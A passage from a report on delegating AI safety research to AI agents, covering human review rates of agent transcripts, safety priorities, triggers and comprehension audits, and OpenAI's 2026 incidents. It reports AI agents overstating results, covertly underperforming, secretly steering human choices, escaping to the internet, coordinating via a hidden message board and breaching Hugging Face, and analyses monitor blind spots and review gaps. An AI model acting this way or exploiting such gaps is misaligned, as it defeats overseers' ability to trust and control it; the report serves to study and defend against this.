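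The models in Epoch AI's study also overstated their results in their write-ups. For a company planning to delegate safety research, this may matter more than the low scores. A weak result that the AI reports accurately wastes time and money, but a manager who believes an exaggerated result may stop looking for a solution.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), researchers rejected AI agents' attempts to answer the questions in the researchers' own unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, so their main weakness was in the research itself. In *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* (April 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had drawn a similar distinction between automating a process that people have designed and automating research as a whole, including having the ideas. He thought the first was already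 possible for many kinds of safety work.

These studies don't settle how well delegation will work. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues concerned AI research in general rather than alignment, and both began with models older than the companies' latest. AI has also improved very quickly at mathematics, where it used to be weak. For now, a company can reasonably delegate a lot of safety engineering and well-defined experiments. If it also let AI choose the research questions or make the final judgement of the answers, it would be relying on a forecast.

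### How much of the agents' work people review

People at AI companies can't read the records of everything agents do, so AI monitors read them and flag suspicious behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues used the companies' own figures to work out how much then reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer.

| Company | What is counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Records that monitors escalated for review | Internal coding work by agents | 0.001–0.01% |
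| Anthropic | About 50 transcripts that people review each week | About 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | The same 50 transcripts | An estimated 50–100 million transcripts each week | 0.00005–0.0001% |

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues inferred it from the company's statement that monitors flag one or two in every thousand. If monitors flag 100,000 a week, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people review about one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only the internal platform that Anthropic uses most.

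The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is for coding work and counts what monitors escalated, while Anthropic's counts what people reviewed, and a "transcript" at one company may cover more work than a record at the other. Neither figure includes the everyday checking that engineers do when they read code an agent wrote for them. Most transcripts are probably routine, so a company could in principle review one transcript in a million and still have people examine every important decision.

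Because people review so few transcripts, much depends on the monitors. If one transcript in 10,000 contained sabotage, there would be at least 5,000 such transcripts a week, but a random sample of 50 would have only about a 0.5% chance of including any. The monitors choose the 50 that people review, so the chance is higher if they choose well. But monitors can miss things, and they may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

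Companies have let outsiders test their monitors by planting faults. Nobody has published a similar test of the human reviewers, and Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate human review or the AI summaries that come before it. Reviewers could also fall behind in an emergency. At 50 flags a week, they would take almost two years to clear an incident that produced 5,000, although a company would presumably assign more people.

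People who review an AI agent's work may not judge it independently. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent was secretly favouring. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. The same paper reports that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. It also cites an OpenAI report, updated in November 2026, on covert underperformance in safety research tasks, which is close to the holding back that Carlsmith feared.

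Delegating more safety research would strain this system. If agents did ten times as much work and people still reviewed 50 transcripts a week, the share they reviewed would fall by 90%. A company could hire more reviewers, rely more on its monitors or accept slower research. In Cotra's starker version of the dilemma, people either check everything and lose much of the speed, or stop checking and give AI the power to take over. Better control and interpretability methods might resolve this dilemma, but companies are counting on future AI to help develop them.

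## Which safety and alignment work to start early

A company that expects to hand much of its safety research to AI still has to decide what its people should do first. Several researchers have published lists of priorities, and most put security near the top. But they disagree about whether to plan around governments and how fast a careful company should build more capable models.

### Hobbhahn's plan for short timelines

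Marius Hobbhahn wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) partly to provoke better answers than his own. He imagined an AI company that fully expected to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 and would follow any safety plan he gave it, as long as the plan caused no more than three months' delay. Hobbhahn thought anyone who gave such a date even a 10% chance needed an answer. He wanted companies to publish their plans, without any secrets, so outsiders could criticise them.

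He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no major new laws or treaties and no company willing to stop racing, and he set two minimum goals under those conditions. One is that a company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. This matters because a thief could run a stolen model without any of the company's safeguards. The other is that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully.

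Hobbhahn sorted the work towards these goals into two layers.

- **Essential measures.** Companies should keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses. They should monitor that reasoning and what the models do, and build safeguards that would work even if a model were scheming and its reasoning were unreadable. They also need to understand how scheming develops, build much better tests and improve security.
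- **Important but lower priorities.** These include better training methods for current models, basic research, openness about the company's safety reasoning, and a culture that puts safety first.

Hobbhahn put basic research in the lower layer because he thought it too risky to count on a breakthrough within two or three years. He also doubted that a company could build the culture he wanted in that time, so he asked that leaders at least agree on what evidence would make them pause, and look for it.

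He originally wrote that a plan without the essential measures would very likely end in catastrophe. When a reader objected, he agreed that it was more accurate to say that omitting them would exceed the risk he thinks humanity should take. Someone who tolerates more risk could therefore accept his reasoning and still leave out some of the measures.

Another reader pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments would not react in time. A plan built around governments would have different priorities, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials and preparing people to explain the risks to them. It would also specify what the other companies should do if one pulled far ahead. Officials can suddenly become interested in a security problem, as American officials did after September 11. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive has since warned the United Nations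 Security Council that AI could move too fast for people to follow. This makes a plan that leaves out governments harder to defend now than it was in January 2025.

Companies have made the most visible progress on monitoring. Hobbhahn suggested analysing 100 million real responses to see how often models did something like scheming. Anthropic's monitors now cover an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on one internal platform. The company could now do a study of that size, though a count of flagged transcripts doesn't measure how common scheming is.

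Progress on the other essential measures looks weaker. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. OpenAI's agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, which shows that its security was not yet good enough for the models it was running.

The companies have published plans, though less detailed ones than Hobbhahn wanted. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all promise in their safety frameworks to test for dangerous capabilities during development, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025). *Have we already lost?* (2026) points out that many companies' frameworks never mention withdrawing a model from use.

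In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considered powerful AI plausible by 2030 and therefore aimed for an "anytime" approach that it could put into practice at short notice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) quotes Anthropic's goal that the study of models' inner workings should reliably detect most problems by 2027. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed a procedure for short timelines in which developers test a model, rewind part of its training if it seems misaligned, and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

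The AI companies had still not said what share of their AI labour would go to safety at crunch time, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), a summary by 80,000 Hours.

### Clymer's plan for a responsible developer

In January 2025, Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a plan for a hypothetical developer that takes the risks seriously. Clymer recommends that the developer spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI speeds up research considerably. The main tasks are raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and building extreme security.

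Clymer and Hobbhahn agree about security and about using AI for safety research. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Clymer commented on Hobbhahn's post. They differ mainly on awareness, which Clymer treats as a top priority and Hobbhahn mostly leaves out.

Clymer's most disputed advice is that the developer should aggressively scale up its models' capabilities in the meantime. The argument is that a company that falls behind has weaker models for safety research and less influence over its rivals. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* makes the related argument that, in the scenario it covers, accepting some risk of losing control early on probably reduces the total risk, because it leaves more time to work on a safe handover once AI is capable enough to take over the work. A project with a large lead could pause earlier, but the roadmap describes such a lead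 as unlikely.

Suppose a careful company pushes hard and gets AI that can do useful safety research in January 2028, six months before its nearest rival. It can spend those six months on safety without falling behind. If it goes more slowly and gets there in July, at the same time as its rival, it has no such margin. But suppose it also started building a secure data centre in January 2027, and the work takes 18 months. The data centre won't be ready until July 2028, so if the company pushes hard, it would have its most dangerous model for six months without adequate protection, and one theft could wipe out its lead.

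The advice therefore makes sense only if slow preparations keep up with the models and the company actually uses its lead for safety. What happened to OpenAI's computing pledge is a reason to doubt that it would. The advice also works badly if every company considers itself the responsible one and speeds up, because then they all get dangerous models sooner and none gains a lead.

Competition also doesn't justify postponing every safety measure. *What AI companies should do*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, gives another list of priorities and argues that they are cheap and important enough for a responsible company to adopt even if its rivals don't.

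Companies have scaled aggressively, though they had commercial reasons to do so anyway. They have also helped to raise awareness. For example, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic joined Chan and colleagues in urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's April experiment was a step towards getting AI to do safety research.

Extreme security is still mostly a proposal. Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly speed up AI development, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, suggests that AI able to automate AI research might need state-level security. The alternative would be a convincing argument that the model is aligned or under control, but perhaps nobody yet knows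 how to make one. The need could arise soon, because Anthropic has announced that it may shortly meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

### Automating a process and automating research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP*, Hobbhahn distinguished automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. Companies can already do the first for much safety work.

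A company can build an automated process before AI is good enough to do every step. When a better model arrives, the company can swap it in and the process improves at once, as happens with coding tools. Hobbhahn expects almost all of this early work to become obsolete once AI matches the best human safety researchers. He still wants companies to do it, because each generation of AI could then start helping to make the next one safer on the day it arrives.

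Building and running an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) shows where people are still needed. Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent would switch off monitoring software to finish a job sooner.

| Step | What AI can do | What people must still check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the danger | Suggest ways an agent could cause harm | Whether this danger deserves a test, and what the company will do if it finds it |
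| Define failure | Write the scoring code | Whether the score measures the right thing; "the agent changed the monitor's settings" is easier to verify than "the agent acted in bad faith" |
| Build the scenarios | Generate thousands of simulated workplaces | Whether they work, and whether they look real enough that the model won't recognise a test |
| Try out the test | Run it on models whose behaviour is already known | Whether it catches a model that researchers trained to misbehave, and clears one that they didn't |
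| Run it | Run and record every scenario | Whether the model might be hiding its abilities or behaving well only for the test |
| Analyse the results | Read, sort and summarise the records | A sample of the original records, including some that the AI considered harmless |
| Act on the results | Set out the evidence | Whether it justifies training further, releasing the model or stopping |

People can find careless mistakes without inspecting every scenario. If 3% of 10,000 scenarios are broken, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). But if an agent has deliberately doctored a single scenario, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including it. Because sampling is a poor check on a scheming agent, a company also needs a reason to trust the model that builds its tests.

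The order of the work matters for the same reason. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence that it is aligned, so Hobbhahn wants researchers to develop ways to measure and reduce this ability before they rely on alignment tests. He also thinks it is easier to automate tests of whether a model will misbehave than tests of what it can do. A weaker model can build a scenario that gives a stronger one an incentive to misbehave, but it may be unable to solve the problems it has to set to test the stronger one's abilities. Such tests can still work if a computer can check the answers.

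Anthropic showed in 2022 that models could write large sets of short test questions. Hobbhahn wanted to move on to agents that continuously build and improve complex scenarios, perhaps a million of them, while people decided which dangers to look for. Agents would choose the dangers themselves only in the final stage.

Companies have moved quickly to automate model testing. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents now generate data and environments for the tests, and summarise, filter and analyse the findings. Human checking may not have kept up. Companies have acknowledged that staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on models for tasks that affect whether an evaluation can be trusted.

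Automating research itself is still mostly a proposal, but people can prepare for that too. Hobbhahn recommends writing well-defined projects for AI to carry out later, and suggests that some researchers might write a hundred proposals instead of running many experiments themselves. Writing projects in advance works better for research that many agents can do in parallel than for research in which each result determines the next question. He also wants measures of progress that are hard to game, because people may have to choose quickly among thousands of AI proposals. Good measures will be hardest to find for work with no clear standard of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that in such work, even AI that isn't scheming could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

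*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests putting off projects that consist mainly of engineering until AI agents can carry out a detailed plan. Suppose a project would take a researcher nine months today, but one month with the agents available a year from now. Starting today would produce the result four months earlier, while waiting would save eight months of the researcher's time. Waiting is the better choice unless someone needs the result during those four months.

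### Work with long lead times

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people preparing today should ask what AI will be comparatively worst at during crunch time. By then, she said, AI will think faster and understand the situation better than anyone can now, so people can contribute most by starting work that takes a long time no matter how clever the workers are.

**Physical infrastructure** includes stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories and systems for detecting new pathogens. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Defence against cyberattacks has less of this problem, because AI can find and repair software faults as fast as it exploits them.

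**Social consensus** takes years because an idea has to become familiar before officials will consider it. Cotra's example is a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development and direct much of AI's labour to safety. AI could help draft the terms, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet and agree. The treaty is still only a proposal, but the idea is better known than it was when Cotra gave the interview in October 2025, because the employees' statement of July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on pacing AI.

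Governments are slow to use AI because officials face rules that companies don't. Cotra worries that regulators will have far weaker tools than the companies they regulate.

Most of Hobbhahn's examples of slow work are inside companies. Improving physical security can take months or years, and so can changing how staff behave. A safety method that needs a lot of computing power also needs support from managers, who will be least willing to give up chips when AI research is moving fastest.

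Ord's point about work that has to be done in stages also applies to some theoretical research. Cotra noted that if each insight depends on the one before, a hundred AIs working in parallel may all have to wait for the first insight.

In the interview, Cotra expected AI to outperform the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. If AI research is automated in 2027 instead, a vaccine factory whose planning starts now will probably not be ready. The factory would still be useful in a natural pandemic, so it is a safer investment than a project whose value depends entirely on one forecast.

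### An order of priority

The table rates the main candidates by lead time, whether AI will soon do the work better, and how useful the work would be if transformative AI took decades to arrive. The ratings are rough judgements based on the arguments above.

| Work | Lead time | Will AI soon do it better? | Useful on long timelines? | When to start, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security for models | Years | Only the planning and software | Yes | Now, because it is slow and a theft would undo other safeguards |
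| Agreement among leaders on what would make them pause | Months | No | Yes, with revisions | Now, because it costs little and will be harder under pressure |
| Vaccine capacity, protective equipment and pathogen detection | Years | Only the design | Yes | Now, because AI can't do much to speed up construction |
| Public and diplomatic groundwork for slowing AI | Years | Partly | Probably, though it may seem premature | Now, because people need time to get used to the idea |
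| Automated evaluations and monitoring | Months | Yes | Partly | Now, because current models need them and better ones can be plugged in |
| Project proposals and measures for judging AI's research | Weeks to months | Partly | Some will go out of date | Soon, beginning with research whose results people can check |
| Basic research on alignment | Years | Unclear | Yes | Continue, but don't count on a breakthrough in time |
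| Large engineering projects that nobody needs yet | Months | Yes | Little | Later, when agents can do most of the work |

Automated evaluations belong near the top of the list, even though AI is likely to do this work better soon. Companies already use powerful agents internally, and an evaluation that isn't ready until next year's model is released can't show what this year's model is doing.

How much basic research to do depends most on timelines. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 has good reason to follow Hobbhahn and move people from basic research to monitoring and security. Someone who expects it in fifteen years should move far fewer, because that is enough time for basic research to produce something better than today's tools. A company that is unsure can keep a smaller group on basic research, because the group would be hard to rebuild quickly if timelines turned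 out to be long.

Hobbhahn thinks no company could put every recommended security measure in place within two or three years, so companies need to decide which to start first. He suggests giving a company's security staff access to new models about three months before release, so they can use the models to find and fix weaknesses first. Companies could do this with their next model, but work on stronger physical protection has to start years before it is needed.

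## How a company can make early preparation happen

A company can agree that stronger physical security takes years and still not start on it this month. Managers may keep putting it off, each team may think another is responsible, or the money may go to the next launch. These causes need different remedies. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from studies of individuals or from other industries, so a company would partly be guessing which ones will work.

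### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied why people don't do things they intend to do. One remedy is an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y" that specifies when and where to act. In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (1997), Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in within 48 hours. Of those who had chosen a time and place to write it, 71% met the deadline, compared with 32% of the rest. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran (2006) later combined 94 tests of such plans and found a medium to large average effect.

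The technique has had weaker results outside the laboratory. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied a company's reminders about free flu vaccinations. About 33% of employees who got an ordinary reminder were vaccinated, compared with about 37% of those whose reminder had a space for writing down a date and time. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) found that having gym members plan their visits made no difference to how often they went. The technique may suit a single task that people keep putting off, such as drafting a first security plan, better than an effort they have to repeat, such as defending safety's share of the chips in every quarterly budget.

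A company can do the equivalent by setting triggers, which are risk thresholds at which it commits in advance to act. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers specify these thresholds, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' frameworks, although several companies have since weakened theirs.

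Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AI self-improvement has been one of three tracked categories since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

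On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it responded with closer monitoring and tighter security. The company's new rules had required monitoring when Astra used tools in training and tests. After the finding, OpenAI required it whenever Astra used tools, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The finding triggered a specific action, as it was meant to. But OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face hack to its own agents less than three weeks earlier and was already tightening its safeguards, so the finding might have had less effect without the hack.

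### From a measurement to an action

A threshold prompts preparation only if someone has to measure it and act on the result. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a workshop with 20 experts. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software researchers and engineers. By then, it should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. It reaches the second when its AI can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. By then, it should be reporting new dangers to its government quickly and be able to protect its models from theft by well-resourced attackers or by the models themselves.

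Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Testing whether a company has reached the first one would mean laying off half its engineers, which no company will do. Clymer and colleagues also estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that waited to reach a threshold before starting would finish most of them more than two years after the deadline. To start in time, it would need earlier signs, such as how much code AI agents write or whether they can do tasks that take people weeks.

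*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes a way to check whether staff understand what they are building. An auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how a model is trained, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have to explain it without help from AI, in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Between them, they must know its design, code and history thoroughly and its results fairly well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can.

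The table turns this proposal into a complete trigger. The three-failure limit, one-week notice and 30-day deadline are made up for the example, and the rest mostly follows Bodkin and colleagues.

| Part | Rule | How people could get round it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Auditors test 17 randomly chosen pieces of work each quarter | Staff say that the agents did the work, so nobody can explain it | Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it |
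| Threshold | One failure counts against that piece of work; three in a quarter count against the whole research division | Managers raise the limit or cut the number of audits | The limit is in the published safety framework, and only the board can change it |
| Who checks | Outside auditors with access like that of staff | Auditors go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access | A separate board reviews their work, and new auditors rotate in |
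| What follows | After one failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work; after three, the division can't release anything | Managers delay the meeting or appeal | The pause stays in force until the meeting or the appeal is over |
| By when | The meeting takes place within a week of notice, and an executive has 30 days to put the problem right | Staff cram for the meeting | Auditors look for records showing that staff understood the work when they approved it |

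If staff couldn't explain a quarter of the company's work, seventeen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But the chance would still be 58% if staff could explain all but 5% of the work, so a single failure is a poor reason to stop a whole division. If it took three failures to stop the division, it would stop about 84% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second. If managers quietly raised the threshold to four, the 84% would fall to about 65%. Because such a small change can greatly weaken the trigger, the company should make the threshold hard to change and any change public.

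Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By mid-2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on code with traceable AI use as they had on code in early 2024. For other code the figure was 46%, so AI authorship can't fully explain the drop. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, which left reviewers less time for each line. Open-source projects may review code differently from frontier companies, but frontier companies use AI at least as heavily.

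No company has tried comprehension audits, and the first pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would not restrict development. Staff could also understand a change well and still miss a flaw that an agent had hidden in it. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues objected more broadly that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. This is a serious problem for triggers meant to detect an intelligence explosion, but it matters less for comprehension audits, because a company whose staff can't explain their own work has a problem whether or not an explosion is coming. Sarma and colleagues advised against automatic responses to capability thresholds, but a pause that ends once someone understands the work causes little enough disruption to be automatic.

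### Premortems and exercises

A trigger covers only dangers that someone has thought of. In a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) cites a 1989 study as showing that the method makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The study, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, examined the reasons people gave without testing whether those reasons were right. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. That could help an overconfident team, but the experiment didn't test whether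 the plan got better.

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a made-up emergency and then discuss what went wrong. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined studies of such debriefs, after real work as well as simulations, and found that the debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. Exercises less reliably lead an organisation to fix the faults they expose. Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a flu pandemic in Britain in 2016, produced 22 recommendations, and officials had completed eight by the time Covid-19 arrived. In 2004 American officials rehearsed a hurricane flooding New Orleans. According to a Senate investigation, the federal emergency agency then put off follow-up sessions over less than $15,000 in travel costs, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the next year.

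An AI company that runs an exercise should give each fault it finds an owner, a budget and a deadline. It should also use the real equipment where it can, because a team that only discusses how it would stop a training run might not find out that the switch doesn't work.

### Budgets, authority and pay

Reserving money for slow work keeps it from being spent on whatever is urgent. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) tested this with a bank in the Philippines, which offered some customers an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. After a year, the savings of customers who received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group. However, the bank enforced this restriction, and a company's leaders can usually undo restrictions they set themselves.

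OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to its Superalignment team did not specify when the team would receive it or on what type of chip. A company could make a firmer promise by giving safety research a fixed share of each month's chip-hours, on the same mix of chips as other research, and requiring the board's approval for any cut. The company could lend unused hours to other teams if it had to return them to safety research later.

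Monitoring needs its own reserve of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. Monitoring would therefore take a sixth of the combined total (0.2/1.2), and a company that had already allocated all its chips would have to take them from other work. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face hack, though it could have done so earlier by accepting slower research. "We've shifted a lot of compute," Sam Altman said in August, in an interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, and he added that the new monitoring had received some of it.

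Naming one person who can stop work reduces the diffusion of responsibility that kept people from helping in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment. Giving everyone that authority can bring the problem back. Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to halt a job they thought unsafe, but nobody stopped the operation before the blowout that killed 11 of them in 2010. People may not recognise the danger, or may expect trouble if they turn out to be wrong. A rule that makes stopping the default helps with both. Under one that OpenAI adopted in August 2026, staff have 30 minutes to prove that a top-priority alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

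Pay and promotion can undermine these efforts. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in a 1991 economic model that when a job includes two tasks and the employer can measure only one, strongly rewarding that task draws effort away from the other. An engineer with a bonus for shipping on time is likely to neglect prevention. A bonus for having few incidents would be worse, because staff could earn it by not reporting them. It makes more sense to reward deliberate actions, such as reporting a near miss or fixing a fault found in an exercise. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest keeping failed audits out of performance reviews, so that staff have less reason to bluff. These proposals seem sound, but there is little evidence from AI companies on whether they work.

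It is easier to pay the person in charge well. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman said the work would include gaining confidence in the safety of systems that can improve themselves. OpenAI now also has a research leader for self-improvement risk. Hiring makes someone responsible for the problem, but doesn't change what other staff have to do to get promoted. The advertisement appeared seven months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, so having the post was not enough to prepare OpenAI for that attack.

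### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had several chances to act before the hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised internet access to May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, and also saw an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged agents using the board to move through the network on June 27, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. When the security team handled an outage in early July, its leaders didn't know about the message board. Agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11.

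A rule to stop any run in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have applied 46 days earlier. The rule might also have stopped harmless runs, and the important alert is easier to pick out in hindsight. But some staff had already seen the behaviour the rule would have covered. OpenAI had no rule requiring a decision in response to what they saw, and no way to get their observation to the people who could make that decision.

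In response, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. The company also isolated research systems from the internet more strictly and expanded its monitoring.

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training tried to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot through a gap in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The new monitoring raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile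 de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian report, adds that OpenAI then found earlier cases. In some, reviewers had assumed that an agent hadn't got out because it hadn't found what it was looking for.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that the model was more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions (Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026)). A company gives up far more by cancelling a finished product than by publishing a policy, so the cancellation is good evidence that a safety review at OpenAI can now stop a release.

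By November the company had turned much of its response into standing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of containment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

OpenAI's halt system, Control Room, can cut off a research job within 35 seconds. According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, the software that runs the models checks whether each job still has permission before producing more output, and refuses every request if Control Room fails. This deals with September's failed shutdown. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system gives the order, so a slow decision would still cause a long delay. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has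 used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as a goal and said they probably could not yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Six weeks later, OpenAI required them for these jobs. OpenAI may have made quick progress, but the approved safety cases may also fall well short of what an aviation regulator would accept.

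Preparing after an incident has some advantages. People know what went wrong, and managers will pay to fix it. OpenAI reported in July that tests built from real failures of an earlier model had led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. The company also responded much faster in September than in the summer, when it took 54 days to get from the first unauthorised internet access to the investigation that uncovered what the agents were doing. In September, it took 18 minutes for a person to start looking. OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The replay favoured the new monitoring, since the company had studied the hack before it built the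 safeguards.

The disadvantages are larger. Other organisations suffered the first failure, and with a more capable model the damage might have been impossible to undo. Repairs also tend to close only the route that agents used last time. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, but agents were back on the internet by July 8. It isolated its networks after the hack, but in September an agent got out through DNS. Late changes are also expensive, and OpenAI acknowledges that the new security requirements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) had recommended doing as much risk work as possible before the final training run, partly to reduce that burden.

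OpenAI could have written most of the rules it adopted between August and November without what it learned from the hack. Long before July, people had proposed isolating dangerous models, monitoring them and deciding in advance who could stop a run. But the company did need experience to learn how its agents would cooperate and which of its systems would fail.

### What a small group can do

Some companies may never adopt such measures, or may do so only after a disaster. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) describes a hypothetical company in a hurry that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, thinks those ten could still reduce the danger substantially, if they were thoughtful, by collecting concrete evidence of risk to persuade others, putting safeguards in place and doing alignment research.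 But they would have little influence, so whatever they did would have to require few resources and make almost no extra work for their colleagues, who would otherwise undo it.

He sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing power. One commenter called this far too generous. If the company had 1,000 researchers, ten people would be 1% of them, and they would probably get an even smaller share of the chips, perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research. OpenAI's experience supports the commenter. Its Superalignment team was larger and had a public promise behind it, but reportedly got 1–2%.

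The same commenter thought that almost every useful safeguard makes someone's work harder, and that ten typical safety researchers would achieve little. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Other readers pointed out that the company might keep the group away from important projects, or learn to stop hiring people like them.

The objections are weaker against having such a group at all than against expecting it to make a reckless company safe, since the group could also prepare for a time when the company becomes willing to listen. OpenAI found people and chips for safety within weeks of the Hugging Face hack. A few employees who already had a costed plan and a list of runs to stop first could have a large influence at a time like that. Shlegeris also wants researchers outside the company to produce work that insiders can use with little effort,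 because far more people who worry about these risks will be outside such a company than in it.

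## What governments and other organisations can see and do

Most people who would have to deal with the effects of automated AI research do not work at the companies that are automating it. They know less about it than the companies' staff, and their institutions usually take longer to act.

### The information gap

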